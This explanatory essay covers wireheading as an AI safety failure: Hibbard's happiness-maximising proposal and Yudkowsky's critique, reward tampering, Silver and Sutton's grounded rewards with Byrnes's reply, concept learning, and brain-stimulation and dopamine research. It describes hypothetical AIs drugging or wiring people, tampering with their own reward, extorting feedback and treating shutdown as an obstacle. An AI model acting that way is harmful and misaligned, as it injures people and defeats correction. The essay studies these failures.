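# When an AI maximises a learned concept of pleasure: wireheading, drugs and the experience machine

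## The plan to build an AI that makes people happy, and the failure predicted for it

Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly. The word goes back to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button. According to AISafety.info, some kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. AI safety researchers use the same word for something they fear an AI might do to people. Suppose a machine has the goal of making people happy, learns from examples what happiness is, and can choose freely among everything it can do. The prediction is that it will put electrodes into people's brains, keep them on drugs or move them into pleasant simulated lives. This requires no malice or malfunction, because these actions score highest on the machine's goal.

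### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard proposed keeping AI friendly by building it to make people happy. Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and much more intelligent ones soon after.

Hibbard proposed to make AI safe through its values rather than through laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots in 1942, which forbid a robot to harm people. He distrusted laws because they are always ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Anything that learns needs values to reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. In animals, these include eating, reproducing and avoiding pain. Hibbard wanted the machine's value to be human happiness.

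Hibbard's plan had two stages. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's recent actions and unhappiness would discourage them. He also wanted the machines to learn to predict future happiness and to treat those predictions as values, along with measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He called the result unconditional love for all humans, and hoped that governments would require it by regulation, much as they regulate household chemicals.

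Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximises average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If nine people score 7 and one scores 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 when the unhappy person dies. His answer was that the machine should care for people as a mother cares for her children, valuing each child and putting her effort where a child needs it. This addresses how to combine different people's scores, but not how the machine arrives at each person's score, which is what his critics attacked.

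### The failure in five steps

The predicted failure needs a few terms. The training data are the examples from which the machine learns. An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for the one that scores highest on some criterion, and a policy is a plan or rule of action that it might follow. The failure then runs like this:

1. In the training data, several things occur together. People who smile and sound cheerful are mostly enjoying themselves, they will mostly say so if someone asks, and many of them have friends, tolerable health and something to do.
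2. From these examples the machine infers a rule for deciding how far something counts as happiness. This rule is its learned concept. Since the features came as a bundle, a rule that leans on only one or two of them can sort the examples about as well as a rule that needs them all; Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, built his case against Hibbard on this weakness of training data.
3. The machine, or a more capable successor with the same concept, becomes able to do things that nobody does in the examples. Its option set, meaning all the policies it can conceive of and carry out, has grown.
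4. It searches the larger set for the policy with the highest score.
5. The winner is a policy that drives up the features the concept relies on and spends nothing on the rest. Depending on the concept, that means electrodes, drugs or simulated lives.

Suppose the learned concept gives a score of 0.7 to a person with good friends and a decent job, 0.85 to the same person at her own wedding, and 0.99 to a person with an electric current running through the right part of her brain. While the AI can organise weddings but can't stimulate brains, it organises weddings, and everyone is pleased with it. Once it can stimulate brains, it does that instead, because the concept has always scored stimulation highest.

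This failure is hard to test for because, as Yudkowsky points out, Hibbard's machine would appear to work correctly while it was too weak to obtain smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Good behaviour in that period may reflect the machine's limited options as much as its goal. Yudkowsky predicted that a more powerful machine would wire human faces into permanent smiles and fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that no competent recogniser would mistake the smiley faces for real smiles.

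### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Economists and managers know a milder version of this problem, which involves proxies. A proxy is a quantity that people measure or pursue in place of what they want, because the two usually go together. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, as exam marks are for learning.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in an article on British monetary policy that a pattern found in economic data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later, blunter wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply moves in step with inflation and start using it to guide policy. Commercial banks would then have a reason to lend in forms that the official statistic leaves out, and the statistic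 would track inflation less closely.

Goodhart's original remark fits the happiness machine better than the slogan does, because it is about a regularity and the conditions it depends on. Smiling and living well were correlated in the examples partly because nobody was producing smiles on a large scale. Once a powerful optimiser starts to do so, the conditions that produced the correlation no longer hold.

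Stuart Armstrong, who has written extensively on how the goals of AI systems go wrong, thinks the comparison with Goodhart's law is close but not exact. In the usual case, an owner hires a manager, and both know roughly what the owner wants, such as a successful company. Because success is hard to measure and the manager has his own interests, the owner ties the manager's pay to the share price as a check on him. With an AI, Armstrong argues, the difficulty is defining the goal, because nobody can write down what happiness is in a form fit for maximising. Whatever the builders write down instead becomes the AI's motive, rather than a check on motives it already has.

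A manager who props up the share price with accounting tricks knows what the owner meant and is evading it, whereas an AI that wires people up has no goal other than its score. This difference could help the AI's builders. An owner gains little by giving a better-informed manager a more complicated target, since every extra clause is another chance to misbehave. The builders could in principle give the AI their best guess at the goal and say how unsure they are about it, and the AI would have no separate interests that would lead it to exploit this.

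Hibbard's machine, though, has both troubles at once. It learns by reinforcement, so something has to measure happiness as it goes along, and the instruments are cameras and microphones. An expression can come apart from the feeling behind it, which is a problem of measurement. The feeling can also come apart from everything else that makes a life go well, and that one belongs to definition. Suppose engineers replaced the camera with a flawless scanner that read pleasure straight from the brain. Forced smiles would stop earning anything. Electrodes would still get full marks, and probably more reliably than before. (A strict hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, would say that they deserve them.)

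### Two things called wireheading

The literature also uses "wireheading" for a failure in which the AI interferes with its own reward signal rather than with people's brains. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can get the maximum reward without winning, by modifying its sensors to always report it. "Reward tampering" is a clearer name for this, because "wireheading" can then be kept for what an AI does to people.

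Everitt and Hutter's notation shows where the two come apart. Let *s* be the state of the world and *u(s)* the reward that a judge would give to that state. The agent never receives *u(s)* directly. It receives

*r = d(u(s))*

where *d* stands for whatever happens to the judge's verdict on its way to the agent. Normally *d* changes nothing and *r* equals *u(s)*. An agent that tampers brings about a state in which *d* returns 1 whatever the judge thinks. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as it can, picks the action with the highest expected *r*, so it will tamper as soon as it can predict that tampering works.

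When an AI wires people up with electrodes, the fault is in *u*, though *d* may work perfectly. The builders used a learned concept of happiness in place of their real aim, and a world full of such people does score highest on that concept.

So a fix for tampering may not help with wireheading, and it can even make the agent rely more on the weak part of its design. One such fix, which Everitt and Hutter credit to a later paper by Hibbard, is an agent that ignores *r*, predicts the state of the world each action will lead to, and ranks those states directly by *u*. This agent has no reason to tamper with its sensors, because a false reading doesn't improve the state of the chessboard. But somebody has to write down *u*, and Everitt and Hutter's example of a goal too vague to specify easily by hand is "make humans happy".

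The consequences also differ. A program that has set its own reward to the maximum might stop doing anything, which AISafety.info counts as possibly benign, although a powerful one might act to stop anyone from changing the reward back. Wireheading people has no such harmless version, because the machine acts on the people themselves.

### The design as proposed in 2025

The plan has a bad reputation, but a close variant of it appears in Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both are among the most prominent people in reinforcement learning. David Silver led reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind and was behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Silver has since left to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found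 AI startup*, 2026). One of its backers, the British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026), says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. This funding supports learning from experience in general, and doesn't show that the company will use anybody's pleasure as its agents' reward.

Silver and Sutton think that AI trained on human writing is becoming limited by what people already know. They also dislike the usual way of rewarding such systems, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. They want "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent working on global warming from carbon dioxide levels. Some of the signals come from people, such as whether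 a cake tasted good, how tired someone is after exercise, or how much a headache hurts. A longer list of possible signals includes likes, income, "pleasure/pain", profit and energy consumption.

That list doesn't include happiness itself, but in a DeepMind podcast Silver came close to Hibbard's wording. He imagined a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being. It would understand people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" and change its behaviour when it upset them.

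The proposal improves on Hibbard's in one respect. Silver and Sutton keep their concept of happiness adjustable, whereas Hibbard would have fixed his before the more intelligent machine began to act on it. Their system has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, changes which signals the network counts and how it combines them. If an agent with the goal of making paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward long before it had used up the planet's resources. Silver and Sutton grant that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

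Steven Byrnes (2025) replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes works on the safety of this type of agent, and he agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this type. He objects that if happiness signals are part of the reward, the AI can score higher by forcing people to give more of them, or by modifying people so that they do. He argues that the second level does not help, because it only chooses among reward functions that are each open to the same kind of abuse, and because an AI can extort user feedback too. He accepts that developers can now switch off a misbehaving agent, edit its reward and try again, but he thinks this stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle.

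Byrnes's argument about switching off depends on a level of planning ability that he places in the future, and how soon or suddenly it will arrive is open to doubt. His point about happiness signals requires less planning ability. In Silver and Sutton's scheme the user is also the judge, so drugging the user is both wireheading and reward tampering. It also disables the safeguard, which depends on people showing when they are unhappy. Users sedated into contentment send no distress signals, so nothing prompts the upper level to make a correction.

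## How a concept of pleasure is learned from examples

Since nobody can write down a definition of happiness for Hibbard's machine, it has to learn from examples, usually by supervised learning. People collect examples, such as photographs of faces, and label each one, say as "happy" or "not happy". A program then searches a large family of possible rules for one whose answers match the labels. The builders keep some of the labelled examples out of this search and test the rule on them before using it.

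At its simplest, a learned concept includes some cases and excludes the rest. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example in which 2, 8 and 14 are labelled as belonging to the concept and 3, 9 and 23 as not belonging. These labels fit "even numbers", which most people will guess, but they fit "every sixth number, starting from 2" and "2, 8, 14 and nothing else" just as well. The three rules differ on numbers outside the examples, such as 4, which only "even numbers" includes.

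The essay then counts the concepts in a slightly larger case. Suppose a program has to learn which days are good for tennis. Days can differ in sky (three values) and in temperature, humidity and wind (two each), which makes 24 kinds of day. A concept can include or exclude each kind independently, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible concepts. A program that treated them as equally likely would learn nothing about a kind of day it hadn't seen, because half of the concepts that fit the examples so far would include it and half exclude it.

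Practical learners avoid this by favouring some concepts before they see any data. For each feature, one program in the essay can only require a particular value, such as warm air, or ignore the feature. That leaves it 109 concepts, and a few well-chosen examples can narrow those down to one. However, it can never learn a rule like "sunny or warm". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of the rules that fit the examples over others. This includes the kinds of rule it can represent, the order in which it finds them, and anything it learned earlier.

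### The shadow argument

In *Magical Categories*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky used this against Hibbard. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A concept sorts each image into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A machine with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible image to pick out one concept from examples.

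Yudkowsky describes labelling as a kind of projection, in which the concept in the labeller's head "cast its shadow onto the training data". The machine learns only from the labelled data, and many different concepts fit the same labels. In his example, the training data contain three smiles with positive labels, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car with negative ones. Later the machine becomes far more capable and encounters new things, among them a microscopic smiley face. One concept that fits the training data counts the smiley face as a smile, and another doesn't. The correct concept is the one its builders wanted, but the labels fit both, so the machine may have learned either, depending on how it generalises.

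This is also Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard's complaint that no competent recogniser would be fooled by smiley faces. Noticing that a smiley face differs from a human face is easy, but deciding whether both belong in the category "smile" is a separate task, and a machine that sees the difference perfectly could still put them together. Hibbard is probably right about smiley faces, since adding a few drawings and statues labelled "not a smile" to the examples would help a lot. But somebody has to think of including them, and Yudkowsky's larger claim is that people won't think of most of the borderline cases a powerful machine could create.

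Some of these cases depend on considerations that played no part in the original labelling. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose relatives fought in court over whether to end her life support. Photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not help a machine decide that case, because nobody then was on life support and the labeller would never have had to think about it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives a similar example from property law. American law used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, since otherwise every long flight would be open to countless trespass suits. No list of earlier ownership cases could have supplied that answer, which required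 some idea of why people wanted landowners to have rights in the first place.

### The tank story and a better-documented case

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a story that, he warns, may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies another 100 photographs that they had kept back for testing. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The other 100 photographs couldn't reveal this, because they followed the same pattern.

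The tank incident probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and what the network had really learned. The story most likely began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, by his own recollection, asked at a talk in the early 1960s whether the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He seems never to have received an answer. The essay also argues that modern image networks are much less likely to make this mistake, because engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images and usually start from a network that has already learned from a very large and varied collection.

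*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a better-documented example from medicine, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the right label very well in training. It would be useless once the network had to diagnose lesions that no doctor had marked yet. Hibbard's machine could come to rely on smiles in the same way.

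### Four features that always occur together

A small example shows how much the labels can leave open. Take four features:

- outward signs of pleasure, such as smiling
- felt pleasure
- believed achievement, meaning that the person thinks they have accomplished something
- real achievement, meaning that they have.

Each case can be written as four digits, one for each feature in the order above, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If the four features are always present or absent together in the training data, the data contain only two kinds of case: (1,1,1,1), which the labellers mark as happy, and (0,0,0,0), which they mark as not happy.

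Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations and therefore 65,536 concepts. The training data fix the answer for two combinations and leave the other 14 open, so 2^14, or 16,384, concepts fit the data. Most of these are arbitrary lists that no sensible learner would settle on. But even if the learner considers only simple rules, which require one or more features and ignore the rest, all 15 such rules fit the data.

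The table shows whether three new cases, and an ordinary good day for comparison, count as happiness under four of the 15 rules. The first case is a smile that wires force onto a person's face. The second is heroin, which gets a 1 for felt pleasure, although that score fits a first dose better than a long addiction. The third is the experience machine, a device imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

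| New case | Signs alone | Felt pleasure alone | Pleasure with believed achievement | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired smile (1,0,0,0) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Heroin (1,1,0,0) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Experience machine (1,1,1,0) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Good day (1,1,1,1) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

All four rules classify every training example and every held-back example correctly, because each example is either (1,1,1,1) or (0,0,0,0). Adding a million more wedding photographs would not change the table.

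An example with some of the features but not others would change this. If the labellers add one heroin user and mark him as not happy, they eliminate three of the 15 simple rules, including "signs alone" and "felt pleasure alone". Of the 12 that remain, four still accept the experience machine. A rule that rejects all three bad cases can still be wrong. "Real achievement alone" rejects them, but it accepts (0,0,0,1), a person who gets a great deal done and is miserable throughout.

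Real data are messier than this, and the features sometimes occur separately. People smile politely when they are bored, get drunk, and celebrate victories that turn out to be miscounts. Such cases rule out some of the concepts, but some are much rarer than others. Polite smiles are common, while hardly anybody has spent years enjoying a wholly imaginary achievement, and if somebody had, the labeller might well have been fooled too.

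### What settles the choice

Yudkowsky's figure of 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts doesn't mean a learner is likely to pick a bad one. People who see 2, 8 and 14 still guess "even numbers", although "2, 8, 14 and nothing else" also fits. With so many concepts available, a learner must rely almost entirely on its inductive bias to choose among them. The count doesn't settle whether a particular machine's bias favours the concept its builders had in mind, which needs to be tested by experiment.

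D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks that were identical except for arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The networks in each set did equally well on data held back from training, but their results differed on stress tests, which used inputs chosen to show what a network was relying on. This happened in every area the researchers tried, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call the problem underspecification. Many rules do equally well on the held-back data, and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one. A rule that also does well on the stress tests may be among them, but nothing in the procedure makes that rule a more likely result.

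The variety of the data also matters. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarises work by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers trained on data with little variety tended to learn a shortcut based on position, which failed on new kinds of data, while those trained on highly varied data learned a general method that carried over. This supports the hopeful side of the argument about tanks, since a system trained on most of the internet has seen far more variety than Hibbard's face-reader would have.

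Training on a wide range of text introduces its own bias, however. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on human judgements to score outputs, and then use it to train other systems. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same human preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

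Across all ten models, those based on Llama tended to rank words about individual success higher, while those based on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, before any training on preferences. When they trained their own reward models on both, using identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove. Ranking single words is very different from ranking plans for somebody's life, and the effect was of medium size. Still, it matters a good deal whether a machine meant to make people happy leans towards love or towards freedom, and here the human labels didn't determine which way the models leaned.

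### Faces, self-reports and choices

The four-feature example assumed that the labellers could see all four features. In practice, labels come from different sources, and each source makes some mistakes more likely than others.

An AI trained on labelled photographs of happy faces learns the outward signs of happiness, because the people who label them can judge only what the faces show. What counts as a smile also depends on the labeller's task. Yudkowsky notes that somebody classifying paintings would say the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though it is only paint.

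Self-reports get closer to the feeling, and in 2004 Hibbard revised his plan to use them. Expressions of human agreement would shape the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness so defined would then reinforce its other behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might end up mass-producing whatever it classed with programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" His objection assumes that the machine learns the words. Suppose instead that it learns what sincere speakers mean. People can report what they feel and what they believe about their lives, but not which of their beliefs are false. Somebody in the experience machine would sincerely say that she was happy and had just finished her novel. So honest self-reports tend to teach the concept in the table's "pleasure with believed achievement" column, because a speaker's honesty doesn't show whether her beliefs are true.

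A machine that learns from people's choices may learn what they are driven towards rather than what they enjoy, because wanting a thing and liking it depend on separate brain processes. Choices look like more solid evidence because people spend time and money on them, and economists often treat a preference as just a disposition to choose one thing over another. Sotala argues that this definition loses much of what matters. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but his purchases show only the first desire. In a psychological test called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Someone who recorded only what the children received would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

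### Learning the means as if they were the end

Even calm and well-informed choices can mislead a learner, because people choose many things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with an example in which an AI assistant learns Alice's tastes from her choices, and she picks vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but it should look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and chose them for her health.

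The paper makes this precise with two quantities. The reward *r(s)* is how good a situation *s* is for the person in itself. The value *V(s)* is how much reward, compared with the average, the person can expect from that situation onwards if all goes as well as it can. For a health-conscious Alice, eating vegetables has low reward and high value. A learned reward *r̂* confuses the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

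*r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β, the degree of confusion, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Marklund and colleagues use a world with only three states to show that even a small β, which gives a machine some credit for useful steps, can be disastrous. In the common state, the reward is 0. From there the agent can try to move to the means, where the reward is −1, but each attempt succeeds with only a small probability ε. From the means it can stay where it is or go on to the goal, where it gets a large reward *M*. After the goal it always returns to the common state.

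For example, let *M* be 100, and let ε be such that a full round takes 100 steps on average, with 98 in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. An agent that keeps going round earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, going round earns 105 per 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. So the agent goes to the means and stays there for good. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get in this world.

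The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any fixed minimum for β, however small, an agent that maximises *r̂* ends up with the worst possible result if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

The paper also shows how a standard training method produces the confusion. People compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the method fits a reward on the assumption that they judge only by the reward within each clip. But people naturally also consider the prospects at the end of a clip. If they do, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, the learned reward is *V* plus a constant, so β is 1. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons can't fix the problem. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

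How far this applies to real systems is less certain, because the theorem covers only the three-state world and the paper grants that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit the formula exactly. Its best practical evidence is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned its reward from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper's example closest to human well-being is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns from transcripts in which good therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. Resisting for a minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves and brings the AI no further reward. The AI may therefore get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

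This is almost the reverse of wireheading, since the patient makes the effort without getting the benefit. It is also evidence against the idea that builders could avoid electrodes and drugs by watching what people choose and ignoring what they feel.

### A wrong concept or a wrong target

In all these cases the machine learns something other than what its labellers meant. Things can also go wrong when it learns the concept perfectly. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine's concept covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Yudkowsky still expects the permanent smiles, because the mistake would lie in having asked for smiles.

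We can tell these failures apart by showing the outcome to the people who labelled the examples. Suppose they were labelling felt pleasure, and the machine has wired someone's face to smile. They will say that this isn't pleasure, which means the machine has learned the wrong concept, and better examples might correct it. If the machine has instead put someone on heroin, they may well say that this is pleasure, but that they never wanted it for her if it meant losing everything else. In that case the machine has the right concept but the wrong target, and more examples of pleasure, however accurate, would only reinforce its classification of heroin as pleasure.

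A machine that learns to count only felt pleasure may or may not have learned the wrong concept, depending on what the labellers were asked to judge. If they were asked whether a person's life was going well, the concept is wrong. If they were asked whether she was enjoying herself, the concept is right, and the fault lies with whoever chose enjoyment as the goal. Hibbard defended his plan by appealing to more accurate recognition, which could correct a wrong concept but would not help if the goal itself was badly chosen.

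## What brain stimulation and drugs do to pleasure

Brain research suggests that felt pleasure is more complicated than in the four-feature example, where it was a single feature that heroin had. Wanting something and liking it usually go together, but electrodes or drugs can strengthen one much more than the other. Some of the most famous subjects of brain stimulation may not have felt much pleasure. An AI that put electrodes in people's brains might therefore fail to give them even pleasure.

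### Rats that stimulated themselves

James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, were studying the brain systems that control sleep when they noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot where it had received a pulse of current. They then built a box in which rats could give themselves the current by pressing a lever. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports what 15 rats did in the box.

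Olds and Milner placed the electrodes in different parts of the brain in different rats. Each day the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's school revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, list the results by site. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, which lies in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. They pressed in 75–92% of the intervals while the lever worked and in 6–21% once it stopped. A rat with its electrode in the caudate, another forebrain structure, pressed in 4% of the intervals in both periods. Two rats with electrodes in part of the midbrain never pressed while the current was on, presumably because they disliked it. NeuWrite West's *Olds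 & Milner, 1954* quotes the two researchers' description of the septal reward's control over behaviour as extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how fast later rats pressed, which these percentages don't show. Rates ranged from about 200 presses an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain to about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 in part of the midbrain. Without current, a rat used to the box pressed about five times an hour or less. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the lever, and they tolerated far more pain for it than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would for food.

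Stories of rats that starved while pressing the lever can't come from the 1954 experiment, because its rats ate normally outside the box. Not every electrode kept rats pressing constantly, either. One of Olds's later rats, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day. When it had the lever for 24 hours straight, it pressed only about 1,000 times in total, as if it had had enough.

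Olds at first wondered whether the rats sought the current or whether a small box with a pedal produced some kind of compulsion. So he put rats in a maze with the current as their reward at the end. They learned the route almost as fast as rats running for food. Their first run of the day, before any current could spur them on, also got faster, from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. The rats were clearly pursuing a goal, but neither maze nor lever experiments can show whether they enjoyed reaching it.

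### What human patients felt

People can describe how brain stimulation feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes in many patients' brains. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) reports on two who could turn on the current themselves. He concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

The physiologist José Delgado described two such patients, apparently the same men, in his book *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (extracted on the website HedWeb). One had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep without warning. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator that counted how often he stimulated each of several points in his brain. He pressed the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient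 and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press it. The second man, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed septal stimulation and often had sexual thoughts during it.

Heath's best-known patient was B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of suicidal depression. The experiment was an attempt to change his sexuality (Scientific American, *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*). In one three-hour session he stimulated himself about 1,500 times, and he protested vigorously when the researchers disconnected him. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) reported that he felt pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, based partly on what he told them and partly on watching him. This is strong evidence that brain stimulation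 can feel very good, but it comes from one patient, and the researchers who reported it needed the stimulation to be pleasant for their treatment to work.

Surgeons have also stimulated the septal area to treat severe pain. The review *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports uneven results. Only one of Gol's six patients in 1967 got satisfactory relief. Schvarcz found that a weak current eased pain and a stronger one brought well-being and relaxation. Tasker reported flushing and nausea.

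*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most detailed case of compulsive use, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes it at length. The patient, a 48-year-old woman, had an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and soon noticed that it also gave her erotic sensations. She liked to run the device continuously at 75% of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength, though these never brought her to orgasm. At the worst stage she did this all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She often tampered with the device to get more current, despite several episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. At times she begged others to keep it from her, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years she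 had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, the left side of her body became weak and numb, her verbal abilities worsened, and her level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. She did get pleasure from the device, at least at first. But anyone who judged her happiness by her use of the dial would have wrongly placed her among the happiest people alive.

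### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, produced the pleasure of rewards. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, now both psychologists at the University of Michigan, believed it too. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds.

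These experiments needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal worked. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, so experimenters can put a liquid straight into a rat's mouth and count its reactions. Drugs that block dopamine didn't reduce the lip-licking, as they should have if dopamine produced pleasure. The researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats when they got something sweet in their mouths.

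The opposite experiment fitted this result. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but it didn't make them lick their lips more often. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting, and that liking depends on something else. They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire. They mean a pull towards a reward, which is often triggered by a reminder of it and can be unconscious.

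Studies of people also suggest that dopamine affects wanting more than pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) adds that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, does not make healthy volunteers report more pleasure. The size of the dopamine surge caused by amphetamine predicts how much people want more of the drug much better than it predicts how much they like it.

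Liking depends more on opioids, a class of chemicals that includes morphine, heroin and some that the brain makes itself. *On the physiology of jouissance*, a paper that connects this research with psychoanalysis, describes "opioid hot-spots" for liking in several places, including parts of the nucleus accumbens and the brain stem. Opioid drugs probably increase wanting too, since they can raise dopamine indirectly by reducing the activity of cells that suppress it.

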